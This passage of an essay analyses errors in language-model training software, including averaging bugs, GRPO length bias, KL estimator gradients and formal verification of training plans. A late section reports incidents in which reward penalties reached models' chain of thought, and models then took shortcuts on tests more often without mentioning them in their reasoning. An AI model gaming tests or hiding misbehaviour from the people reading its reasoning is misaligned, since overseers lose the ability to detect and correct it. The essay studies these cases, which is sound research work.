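The formula helps to explain how the bug survived. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) reports that programmers carried the code over from pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training. In pretraining, programs usually pack texts into blocks of equal length, so the factor is 1 and there is no error. In fine-tuning, developers then train the model on example answers that vary in length, so almost every step has an error. The same error occurs when several GPUs each average over their own share of the batch before the pipeline averages across them.

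### What the bug did to models

One popular theory was that rounding caused the discrepancy, but accumulating the gradients in a 32-bit format did not help. Daniel and Michael Han trained with a batch of 16 texts, divided into mini-batches in five different ways, and found a higher loss the more mini-batches they used. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves coincided, which showed that the denominator was the cause. They fixed this by first counting the predicted tokens in all the mini-batches, then dividing each mini-batch's summed loss by that total. In the example this gives 20/110 + 100/110, or 1.09, however the program splits the batch.

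They also measured the distance between the trained weights and those of a full-batch run, as the square root of the summed squared differences. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches increased, and they attributed 0.0068 to rounding. The fix clearly reduced the distance, but the reported reduction of more than tenfold is hard to reconcile with the rounding figure.

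Daniel and Michael Han also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss, so that short texts have a higher loss per token. If the short text in the example had a mean loss of 1.0 and the long one 2.0, the faulty loss would still be 1.5, but the correct loss would be 210/110 = 1.91, so the faulty loss can be too low as well as too high. A higher loss is also weak evidence of a worse model, because the two programs average the same token losses in different ways.

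Test scores are better evidence, and they suggest a modest effect. Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on worked solutions to mathematics problems, using OpenRLHF, a training framework that still had the bug in April 2026. Fixing only the averaging raised the mean score across three seeds and six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.8 to 0.9, about as large as the gain, so nobody could have inferred the bug from a few scores.

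A second bug, in the DeepSpeed library, affected the same framework. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer in the computer's main memory, which means copying the accumulated gradient there before each update. From September 2024, it copied only the first mini-batch's gradient and lost the rest. Fixing this bug alone raised the mean score from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0.

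These bugs also misled researchers. Several papers had reported new training methods that beat the standard recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuned models in their comparisons came from the faulty software. After Limozin and colleagues fixed the software, the standard recipe beat every new method they evaluated by at least 3.8 points on mathematics benchmarks.

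If U is the full-batch update, both bugs are errors, however large or small their effects, because the optimizer receives something other than the full-batch gradient. People did defend the average of averages, though it is hard to imagine anyone defending dropping all but the first mini-batch.

### Bug or legitimate choice

In the Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug". The old behaviour weights every text equally, whereas the fix weights every token equally, and in the commenter's view the developer may prefer either.

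Another commenter replied that this is not really a choice, because only the fix maximises the probability of the data. The argument comes from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the weights that make the training data as probable as possible. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the loss of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. Write P for the probability of the short text and Q for that of the long one. The full-batch loss is then

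−(1/110) · log(P · Q)

so lowering it means raising the probability of the two texts together. The average of averages is

−½ · [(1/10) · log P + (1/100) · log Q] = −(1/200) · log(P¹⁰ · Q)

which is the loss for a data set that contains the short text ten times and the long one once. Nobody collected such a data set.

This reply explains well why the token average is the natural default, but it doesn't settle the matter. It binds only developers who want maximum likelihood on the data as collected, and many do not, since they routinely repeat some sources and thin out others. It also proves slightly too much. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* points out that even the ordinary token average treats tokens unequally across batches: a token counts for 1/110 in a batch with 110 predicted tokens and for 1/220 in a batch with twice as many. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) removes the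 inequality by dividing by the same constant in every batch. Strict maximum likelihood would favour that constant, and would then find fault with the full-batch average that the fix restored. (Adam complicates the picture, because its running averages rescale the gradient, so these weights do not translate directly into sizes of updates.)

Developers also deliberately give texts equal weight. A code listing in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) divides each text's loss by the number of predicted tokens in that text and calls this standard. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes fine-tuning in two stages. The first stage averages the loss over all output tokens, and the second averages it within each conversation and then across conversations to stop long answers from dominating. The developers added the second stage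 because single-stage fine-tuning had made the model markedly worse at giving short answers to long inputs.

Daniel Han replied in the discussion that full-batch training weights all tokens equally, and that the fix makes accumulation equivalent to full-batch training. His argument is narrower than the one from maximum likelihood, and I think that makes it stronger. Accumulation is meant to save memory by splitting a batch, so the split should not change the mathematics.

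The old behaviour is also hard to defend as a feature because its effect depended on how texts were grouped into mini-batches. The faulty program gave equal weight to mini-batches, which amounts to equal weight for texts only if each mini-batch contains one text. Suppose there are four texts with 10, 10, 100 and 100 predicted tokens. If the program puts the two short texts in one mini-batch and the two long ones in the other, tokens of the short texts get 5.5 times their proper weight. If it pairs each short text with a long one, every token gets its proper weight. The developer's data and settings are the same in both cases, and only the shuffling differs. A developer who wanted equal weight for texts would not have got it in the second case, and nobody seems to have wanted a rule that depends on the pairing.

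Some training interfaces now make the developer's intention explicit. Fireworks, a company that offers model training as a service, lets users divide the accumulated gradient by the number of tokens, by the number of sequences, or by nothing. Its default for ordinary fine-tuning is the number of tokens. For methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its recipes use the number of sequences, so that each pair counts equally. For the two texts in the earlier example, the main options give:

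| Declared rule | Loss | Weight of a token in the short text | Weight of a token in the long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.09 | 1/110 | 1/110 |
| Average within each text, then over texts | 1.5 | 1/20 | 1/200 |
| Sum over all tokens | 120 | 1 | 1 |

Summing the loss is also a serious option. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, traced a problem in its own fine-tuning largely to the averaging bug. It switched to a summed loss, which does not depend on how the software splits the batch, and searched for a new learning rate to suit that loss.

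Whether a loss of 1.5 is an error therefore depends on what the developers declared. Hugging Face had promised equivalence with the larger batch, so its software was in error. If a team had declared equal weight for texts and put one text in each mini-batch, the same code would have computed the intended update, and installing the fix would have introduced an error. The IEC definition allows for this, because "theoretically correct" always means correct according to some theory. For tool qualification, the developers therefore have to write the rule down before an assessor can find fault with the program.

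### Proving that a program follows the algorithm

Once U is written down, one can sometimes prove that a program computes U for all weights and batches, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, did this for Certigrad, a small training system written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about programs. One example is the function log(1 + e^x), whose slope is e^x / (1 + e^x). If a programmer writes 1 / (1 + e^x) by mistake, a test that checks only x = 0 will miss the error, because both formulas give ½ there. The proof will fail, because Lean reduces it to the false claim that the two formulas are equal for every x. That claim includes the correct formula, so the programmer can see what the program should have used.

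Certigrad trained networks that make random choices as they compute, so the gradient computed at each step had no single correct value. Selsam and colleagues instead proved that the sampled gradients are unbiased, meaning their average over all the random choices equals the true gradient. A specification can therefore cover a random procedure without fixing its outcome. They used Certigrad to train a network on images of handwritten digits and got results comparable to those from TensorFlow, a standard framework.

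Large language models need a different approach because their training software is far too big to rewrite in Lean. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the part of the pipeline that divides the work among GPUs, where they counted 79 bugs in three training systems. This division is a good target for proof because it has a natural reference, the same calculation on one imaginary GPU with unlimited memory.

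The TrainVerify system compares two graphs. One, the logical model, is the calculation for a single GPU. The other, the execution plan, also includes which GPU does which part and when the GPUs exchange results. In both graphs, the nodes are operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the edges are the arrays of numbers that pass between them. The training framework usually records only the forward pass, so TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the weight update and quantities such as the size of the gradient.

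TrainVerify then replaces the numbers with symbols that can stand for any real number. Matrix multiplication is made up of sums such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. In the execution plan for this sum, one GPU computes a₁b₁, another computes a₂b₂, and the two exchange their results and add them. TrainVerify passes the comparison to Z3, a program that either finds values that make two formulas disagree or proves that there are none. Z3 proves that no such values exist for the correct plan. If the plan omits the exchange, the first GPU has only a₁b₁, and any values that make a₂b₂ nonzero, such as a₂ = b₂ = 1, are a counterexample.

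Z3 could not handle the formula for a whole language model at once, so TrainVerify divides the proof into stages. The framework records how it split or copied each array, and TrainVerify uses this record to find matching points in the two graphs. For each stage, it proves that if the inputs match, the outputs match. Because each stage's outputs are the next stage's inputs, the stage proofs together prove the whole step. The computer can work on many of these proofs at the same time.

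A single stage may still contain arrays with millions of entries. Most of these are redundant for the proof, because every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different numbers. TrainVerify therefore shrinks the arrays to a few entries along each dimension. It cannot shrink every dimension to 1, because a sum with one term requires no addition, so a missing addition would go unnoticed. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations with this regular structure, equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size.

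With these techniques they took 8.0 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, on 8,192 GPUs, and 9.0 hours to verify one for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs. Both proofs ran on a single 32-core machine, though one with 1.34 terabytes of memory. Training at this scale takes weeks, so the checking adds little to the total time.

The researchers also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for a smaller model, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It also found a new bug in example code for nnScaler, the framework they built it on. Some plans cut a long text into pieces for different GPUs without cutting the table of word positions to match, so the model would have treated every piece as the start of a text.

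Later work makes such checks faster. In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply rewriting rules that preserve the meaning of a calculation until the two graphs become identical or no more rules apply. Their tool, Scalify, verified a graph for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in under three minutes on a six-core processor and found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software. They tested it only on graphs for running a finished model, not for training one. A failed check is not conclusive proof of an error, because Scalify may lack a rule needed to show that two graphs are equivalent.

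In ISO 26262 terms, TrainVerify resembles the dedicated checker that ZVEI's guideline recommends running on a code generator's output. It examines each plan rather than the software that produced it, so it could support high confidence in detecting errors in the division of work, but not elsewhere in the pipeline.

### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs are about real numbers, so they ignore rounding. One advantage is that a plan can be proved correct whatever order it adds numbers in, as a sensible definition of error should allow, without setting a tolerance. But a plan can also be proved correct when rounding makes its result useless.

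The proofs also cover only what their makers modelled. Certigrad uses an existing library, Eigen, for its matrix calculations, and Selsam and colleagues note that their theorem holds only if Eigen computes the same functions as the versions in the proof. TrainVerify represents each operation by its mathematical definition and does not check the code that runs it on the GPU or sends numbers between GPUs. It would have approved a plan containing Donaghy and colleagues' defective attention routine, because it assumes that the code computes attention correctly. It also models the optimizer as a simple local update and omits memory buffers, so it would probably have missed the DeepSpeed bug, which lost gradients while copying them.

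The most important assumption is that the logical model is right. If developers wrote the average of averages into the logical model, TrainVerify could still prove that thousands of GPUs reproduce it faithfully. *TorchLean* (2026), which presents a framework for writing and verifying neural networks in Lean, makes the same point about proofs that a finished network is robust. Such a proof can be valid even if the network has the wrong padding convention or attention mask and therefore performs a calculation that nobody intended.

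Sometimes the developers intend the plan to differ from the logical model. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the numbers inside a network using averages over the whole batch, but many programs use averages over each GPU's share instead to reduce communication. A strict proof would fail, so Lu and colleagues let the user declare the approximation acceptable, and TrainVerify then replaces it with the exact calculation before comparing. The proof therefore applies to a slightly different plan from the one that runs. That seems reasonable if the developers mean to accept the difference, but once again the discrepancy is permitted because a person has declared it acceptable.

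### Details that nobody wrote down

A proof needs a complete specification of U, which published descriptions of training algorithms rarely give. For example, "minimise the average loss" doesn't specify which average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls this a choice that most people don't know they are making. It describes two runs that differ only in the line that computes the average, one of which drifts towards concise answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds another option, dividing by the maximum allowed length, which puts all tokens on the same scale while still letting longer answers contribute more.

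Smaller gaps in the intended algorithm are common. The ReLU curve has a corner at 0 and therefore no slope there, so programmers pick a value by convention, usually 0. Many training recipes shorten any gradient that exceeds a certain length, but they don't always specify whether to do this before or after averaging across GPUs. The model can't predict the first token of a text because nothing comes before it, so a program that divides the loss by the number of tokens has to leave that token out of the count. Hugging Face's current software does so for ordinary language models. But if a developer supplies a custom loss function that averages over its own mini-batch and ignores the total token count, the software divides by the number of mini-batches, which again produces an average of averages.

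Two parts of a program can each follow a sensible rule and still produce a wrong result together. For example, Fireworks warns users about combining a loss function that already divides by the number of tokens with a server that divides by it again. Either division is reasonable by itself, and dividing twice is an error only if somebody has specified what the whole update should be.

If the code is the specification, it settles all such details, but the program can then never depart from it and so can contain no errors. The reference has to come from somewhere else, such as a written derivation or a documented guarantee. Even a paper and its official code may disagree. Where no independent statement covers a detail, the program's behaviour there is neither correct nor wrong. An assessor can still ask the developers to decide, and they can settle the ReLU corner in one sentence.

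### Rules that change during the run

Large training runs last for weeks, and engineers intervene along the way. When the loss jumps, they commonly return to an earlier checkpoint and either lower the learning rate or skip the batches that came before the jump. They may also replace a slow routine or change the mix of data. After such changes, the final weights come from an algorithm that nobody had written down when the run began.

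In the one-weight network, a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight from 1 to 3.5 and then to −0.25, further from 2 with every step. An engineer notices, resets the weight to 1, lowers the learning rate to 0.1 and lets the run converge. The initial learning rate was a poor choice, but no step was an error, including the discarded ones, because each followed the rule in force at the time.

Much of this fits the definition if the settings become an input to the update rule, written U(w, s, B, h), where h stands for the learning rate and everything else engineers may alter. A log records h for every step, along with every return to a checkpoint and every skipped batch. An assessor can then check each step against the settings that applied to it.

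Engineers can rely on the log to identify errors only if they write each entry before the steps it governs. A team training with one text per mini-batch might discover the averaging bug halfway through the run. If it could then write in the log that it had always intended to weight texts equally, thousands of wrong steps would count as correct, even though no number had changed.

Even an accurate log provides no reference for judging the engineer's decisions. It can show that the engineer lowered the learning rate to 0.1 and that the program then used 0.1, but no function determines whether 0.1 was the right response, or whether the run should have gone back 1,000 steps instead of 100. A team could write such a function in advance, for example a rule to return to the last checkpoint and halve the learning rate whenever the loss doubles within ten steps. The intervention would then be part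 of the algorithm, and failing to carry it out would be an error. Without such a rule, an assessor can check whether the run followed each version of the algorithm while it applied, but has no reference for checking the change from one version to the next.

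## When the code does what was written but not what was meant

Developers choose an update rule U because they expect it to raise some reward or lower some loss, and they choose the reward or loss because they want a useful model. Either choice can be wrong. If a program is judged only against U, it counts as correct even when it carries out a mistaken rule.

### Levels of intention

Suppose a company wants a language model that solves mathematics problems. This is its purpose. It decides to train the model to earn the highest possible average reward, where a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. This is the training objective. It then picks a published algorithm for raising the average reward, programmers turn the algorithm into code, and GPUs execute the code. Each level serves as the reference for the one below it:

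| Reference | What can depart from it | Example of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training objective | Nonsensical reasoning earns the full reward if the final number is right |
| Training objective | Algorithm | The update rule favours something other than a high average reward |
| Algorithm | Code | The program omits an average |
| Code | Execution | A damaged chip multiplies incorrectly |

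The same run can be correct in one row and wrong in another. When the one-weight program left out the average, its execution matched its code, but its code did not match the algorithm. Most ways of finding errors also cover only one row. Rerunning a program on a fault-free chip checks its execution against its code, and Certigrad's proofs check code against an algorithm. Neither method can show that the algorithm was a bad way to pursue the objective.

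The philosopher Raymond Turner argued in *Specification* (2011) that a text becomes a specification, rather than a description, when people give it authority over the thing it describes. If the two then disagree, the thing is wrong, whereas if a weather forecast and the weather disagree, we blame the forecast. The same page of formulas could describe what a training program happens to do or prescribe what it must do. The program can contain an error only if someone intends the page as a prescription, and the wording alone may not show whether anyone did.

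### Can software malfunction?

Philosophers of computing have distinguished similar levels of error in ordinary software. Turing separated errors of functioning, in which the machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which the program is badly designed. Fresco and Primiero refined this into a longer classification in *Miscomputation* (2013). *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) summarises their classification, in which a mistake is a conceptual error, such as an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system's architect wanted. A failure (in a different sense from the safety standards') is a material error, such as a badly formulated requirement or a poor implementation of a good one. Slips are errors in the syntax or meaning of the code, most of which programming tools now catch. Operational malfunctions are hardware breakdowns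 while the program runs.

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) concluded that software in a strict sense cannot malfunction. They distinguish two ways an artefact can go wrong. It dysfunctions if it does its job less well than one may justifiably expect of its type, like an old windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand.

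They judge whether something is dysfunctional by comparing it with others of its type. A wiper is defective because other wipers of the same type do better. But every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can do worse than the others unless the hardware fails, which is a hardware malfunction. They imagine a program that should multiply x by y but was written to add them. Every copy adds correctly, so the software performs the function it was given, and the error is the designer's. They say a faulty compiler doesn't change the argument, because the compiler is also a program and the same reasoning applies to it.

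A type of program can misfunction only in a looser sense. If one word processor restarts whenever the user indents text in a right-to-left language, and a comparable one doesn't, we can say that the first type misfunctions. Floridi and colleagues think even this is ultimately an error in design or specification.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, object that the argument presupposes that software's creators have complete control over it. According to Buda and colleagues, they also question whether software is self-contained, since so many people and programs take part in running it. The disputed example is a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online*. One of its files had the same name as a file that Windows used for starting up, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the game's designers. On de Haas and Houkes'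 account, as Buda and colleagues read it, part of the blame moves to the Windows engineers who failed to block a problematic deletion. Buda and colleagues answer that this only shifts responsibility from one set of engineers to another. They seem right about that, though the objection still has force for training pipelines, which combine libraries from many makers who may never have agreed on what the whole should do.

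Safety engineers count a wrong line of code as a fault, whatever philosophers call it. One could also argue the opposite, that if the adding program adds correctly, perhaps it has miscomputed nothing, and only a physical breakdown is a malfunction. But the first question in tool qualification is whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error into the product. If defects in a compiler's source code were not malfunctions, the answer would nearly always be no, and nobody classifies tools that way.

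The argument is still right that a bug is a mismatch between a program and something outside it, so rerunning the program can't reveal the bug.

Buda and colleagues apply the levels to machine learning and reach a position close to premise 4, that weights have no reference. They argue that the trained model has no functional specification of its own, because training extracts its function from data. But the software that does the training is an ordinary program with a specification, so it can contain ordinary errors, which they treat as design errors of the whole system. These include inconsistent settings, such as using binary cross-entropy loss with a ReLU function at the network's output. The loss takes the logarithms of p and 1 − p, where p is meant to be a probability, but ReLU can output 3, and log(1 − 3) is undefined. We can identify this error without knowing what the developers wanted,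 because no program could carry out both of their instructions.

### A flipped sign and a misleading name

In other cases the code is consistent, and one has to know what was intended to recognise the error. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported that, during their early work on training language models with human ratings, they had reorganised their code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model therefore learned to write what people would rate worst. Since the raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, it soon wrote nothing else. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a term that keeps the model close to normal language, so the text stayed fluent. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

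This was an error in the code. The purpose, objective and algorithm were what the team wanted, but one sign did not match them. The optimizer worked properly and maximised the number it received. A rerun, a crash report or a smooth loss curve would probably not have exposed the bug, but anyone who knew what the reward was for could see it in the first few outputs.

Weight decay is a case where the programmers copied the formula correctly and the formula was the problem. Developers often want large weights to shrink a little at every step, which tends to help a network on new examples. With a small constant λ, this gives

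w_new = (1 − η · λ) · w − η · g

The traditional alternative to weight decay is an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2) · w² to the loss. The gradient becomes g + λ · w, and plain gradient descent computes w − η · (g + λ · w), which is the same update as weight decay. For decades, people used the two names interchangeably.

Under Adam, an L2 penalty and weight decay have different effects. For a weight of 10 with a gradient of 5 and λ = 0.01, the penalty raises the gradient to 5.1. Adam's first step has size η regardless of the gradient's size, so the penalty doesn't change it, but true weight decay would move the weight a further 0.1 · η. On later steps, Adam divides the penalty by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter showed this in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2019), and noted that common implementations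 of Adam applied an L2 penalty and often called it weight decay.

A developer who wants every weight to shrink by the same fraction but chooses Adam with an L2 penalty has picked the wrong algorithm, even if the code implements it exactly. If another developer wants to minimise the loss plus (λ/2) · w², Adam with the penalty is the right choice, and AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's corrected version, departs from the objective. One therefore can't tell from the code alone which program contains the error.

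### The length bias in GRPO

Some mistaken algorithms spread because many people implement them faithfully. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, is a popular reinforcement learning method for problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

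A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. Ignoring a safeguard that limits large changes, the weights move in the direction

(1/G) · Σ_i (1/L_i) · Σ_t A_i · ∇ log π(token t of answer i)

where G is the number of answers, L_i is the length of answer i in tokens, π is the model's probability for a token given the text before it, and ∇ stands for the gradient.

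If the objective is a high average reward, its gradient has the same form, up to a constant, but does not divide by L_i or by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified both divisions as biases.

Suppose a group has two right answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, also of 100 and 400 tokens. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of 1/100 in the short answers and 1/400 in the long ones. Per token, the short right answer is reinforced four times as strongly as the long one, and the long wrong answer is penalized a quarter as strongly as the short one. This gives the model an incentive to make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

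Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation changes the balance between questions. When half the answers to a question are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. When one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division multiplies them by about 4.1. This gives very hard and very easy questions extra influence, and it isn't clear that anyone intended that.

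Papers disagree about how much harm the length bias does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that it may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept growing during training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) fits this explanation: it compared two simpler training methods and found that the one using both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one using only right answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained with GRPO, tended to give longer answers when it was wrong, but wrong answers might be longer anyway because hard questions take more work. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is not very significant in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers to each step roughly balance, and that it is larger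 in a related method, GSPO. Whatever the size of the effect, the formulas show that the algorithm departs from its objective.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a corrected version called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found the division by length in many open-source implementations of PPO, an older method that GRPO simplifies. The division was unintended there and, as with gradient accumulation, it matters because the texts vary in length. The same operation therefore follows the published algorithm in a GRPO program but is a coding error in a PPO program, even though it biases both in the same way. An assessor who only compared the code with the algorithm would accept the GRPO program and reject the PPO program.

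### A penalty with the right value and the wrong gradient

The penalty that Dr. GRPO drops contains a less visible fault. Developers usually don't want a model to drift too far from a reference model, often a copy from before reinforcement learning began. GRPO therefore penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities π and the reference model's probabilities ρ. For a single token this is

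KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_a π(a) · log[π(a) / ρ(a)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens a. To avoid computing the whole sum, programs estimate it from the tokens that the model actually produced. With r = ρ(a)/π(a), a popular estimator called k3 is

k3 = r − 1 − log r

Over tokens drawn from π, r averages exactly 1, because Σ π(a) · ρ(a)/π(a) = Σ ρ(a) = 1. The first two terms of k3 therefore cancel on average and leave −log r, whose average is the KL divergence. So k3 has the right average, and people prefer it to −log r alone because it varies less from token to token.

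GRPO puts k3, an estimate of the KL divergence, into the loss and lets the software differentiate it, which gives the wrong gradient for the divergence. A change in the weights changes both the value of k3 for each token and how often the model picks each token. Differentiating k3 for tokens that the model has already picked leaves out the second effect. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the gradient of an average isn't the average of the gradients when the probabilities used to take the average depend on the weights.

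Working out both gradients shows the difference. Each is an average over tokens drawn from π:

- The gradient of KL(π‖ρ) is the average of (−log r) · ∇ log π(a).
- The gradient that k3 gives in the loss is the average of (1 − r) · ∇ log π(a).

The factors −log r and 1 − r are nearly equal while the two models are still similar and r is close to 1. If the model picks a token ten times as often as the reference model would, r is 0.1 and the factors are 2.3 and 0.9. If it picks the token a tenth as often, r is 10 and the factors are −2.3 and −9.

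A model that chooses between two tokens gives definite numbers. Say its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model's are 0.5 and 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.368. The value of k3 is 0.143 for the first token and 2.391 for the second, and 0.9 · 0.143 + 0.1 · 2.391 = 0.368, exactly as it should be. Let the model's only weight be the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. As this weight increases, log π rises at a rate of 0.1 for the first token and falls at a rate of 0.9 for the second. The correct gradient is then

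0.9 · 0.588 · 0.1 + 0.1 · (−1.609) · (−0.9) = 0.198

whereas k3 in the loss gives

0.9 · 0.444 · 0.1 + 0.1 · (−4) · (−0.9) = 0.400

A developer who plots the penalty during training will see the correct value, 0.368, even though the penalty's gradient with respect to the weight is about twice as large as it should be.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that GRPO and other popular methods use k3 in the loss in this way. According to *What Broke & Why*, nearly all GRPO implementations are affected. It advises moving the KL term from the loss into the reward until libraries ship a fix. But this works only with a different estimator, because *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that k3 also gives a biased gradient in the reward. In the two-token example, the move would make things worse. The gradient would become 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202, which has the wrong sign, so the penalty would push the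 model further from the reference. The plain estimator −log r gives the correct gradient in the reward.

Another remedy is to keep the term in the loss and replace k3 with half the square of log r, known as k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that the gradient of k2 is right on average if the tokens come from the current model, and proposes reporting the value of k3 while using the gradient of k2. If the tokens come from a slightly older version of the weights, as they often do, this gradient is biased too.

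Textbook formulas can be wrong too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, inverts the ratio r in its formula for k3, giving it as π/ρ. Code that followed this formula would get an average of 0.272 in the two-token example, so even the value would be wrong. The mistake is easy to correct by checking the formula against the definition of KL divergence, the quantity k3 is meant to estimate.

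### Penalties that reached a model's written reasoning

Several laboratories have reported an error that could occur even with every formula right, unlike the faults so far, which all involve a formula. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it to check whether a model is cheating, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. If training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

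In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. References to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though the exact figures may not carry over to other models because there was only one run of each kind.

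Reinforcement learning allows a reward to depend on the reasoning. A team that wanted tidy reasoning might use the same code on purpose and get the same weights. Google's run contained an error because Google does not intend to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The case is more like the overheating camera than the worn wiper, because the penalty applied to the solutions, as intended, but had a harmful side effect on something else. Floridi and colleagues insist that taking pictures without burning anyone is a constraint on how a camera does its job, not part of the job. They also hold that a type of artefact misfunctions only by comparison with one that does the same job without the side effect. The run with hidden reasoning comes close to providing that comparison.

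Anthropic has had the same problem at least twice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviews the company's disclosures. One technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

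Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% are affected, the same inspection would find the error about 1% of the time. Redwood Research also proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample and checking whether the reward changes. Both checks depend on the inspector knowing that the reward should ignore the reasoning, and Redwood Research thinks miscommunication about this may have contributed to the problem.

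A still earlier model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, but apparently because Anthropic had no clear view on whether to avoid this. The computation was of the same kind as in the later cases, but it is doubtful whether it was an error, because there was no settled intention for it to depart from.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI accidentally gave graders (language models that score other models' work) access to the reasoning of several models during part of their training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of the samples. OpenAI discovered the exposure when it built an automatic detector and ran it on past training runs. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. It also retrained GPT-5.4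 Instant without the exposure and saw no difference on that measure, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The rest remains because an influence too weak to measure in the grader could still add up over a very large amount of training.

So it is fairly certain that OpenAI made an error, but the error may not have done any harm. Harm is also possible when the code has no error. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's answers alone can affect how it reasons. A pipeline could therefore hide all reasoning from its graders, as its developers specified, and still produce a model that conceals its plans, in which case the rule would have failed in its purpose even though the code implemented it correctly.

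### Is a bug only a result that people dislike?

One objection to defining errors by intention is that intentions are vague and often unrecorded, and people revise them after seeing the result. If so, "bug" may just be a label for results that people dislike.

Floridi and colleagues give a good example for this objection, in which the makers of the restarting word processor never thought about indenting right-to-left text. When users find the problem, the makers fix it, add the case to the requirements and write a test for it. People then say that the old version malfunctioned, although no requirement covered the case at the time.

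Buda and colleagues compare two uses of Microsoft software that its designers had not foreseen. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man in Japan, made paintings with the drawing tools in Excel, a spreadsheet program. Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, wrote the ILOVEYOU virus using macros, small programs that run inside documents. The developers promoted Horiuchi's use and improved Excel's drawing tools, but they changed the software to prevent de Guzman's. Neither use was in the original specification, and people's opinions of the results determined which one became a feature.

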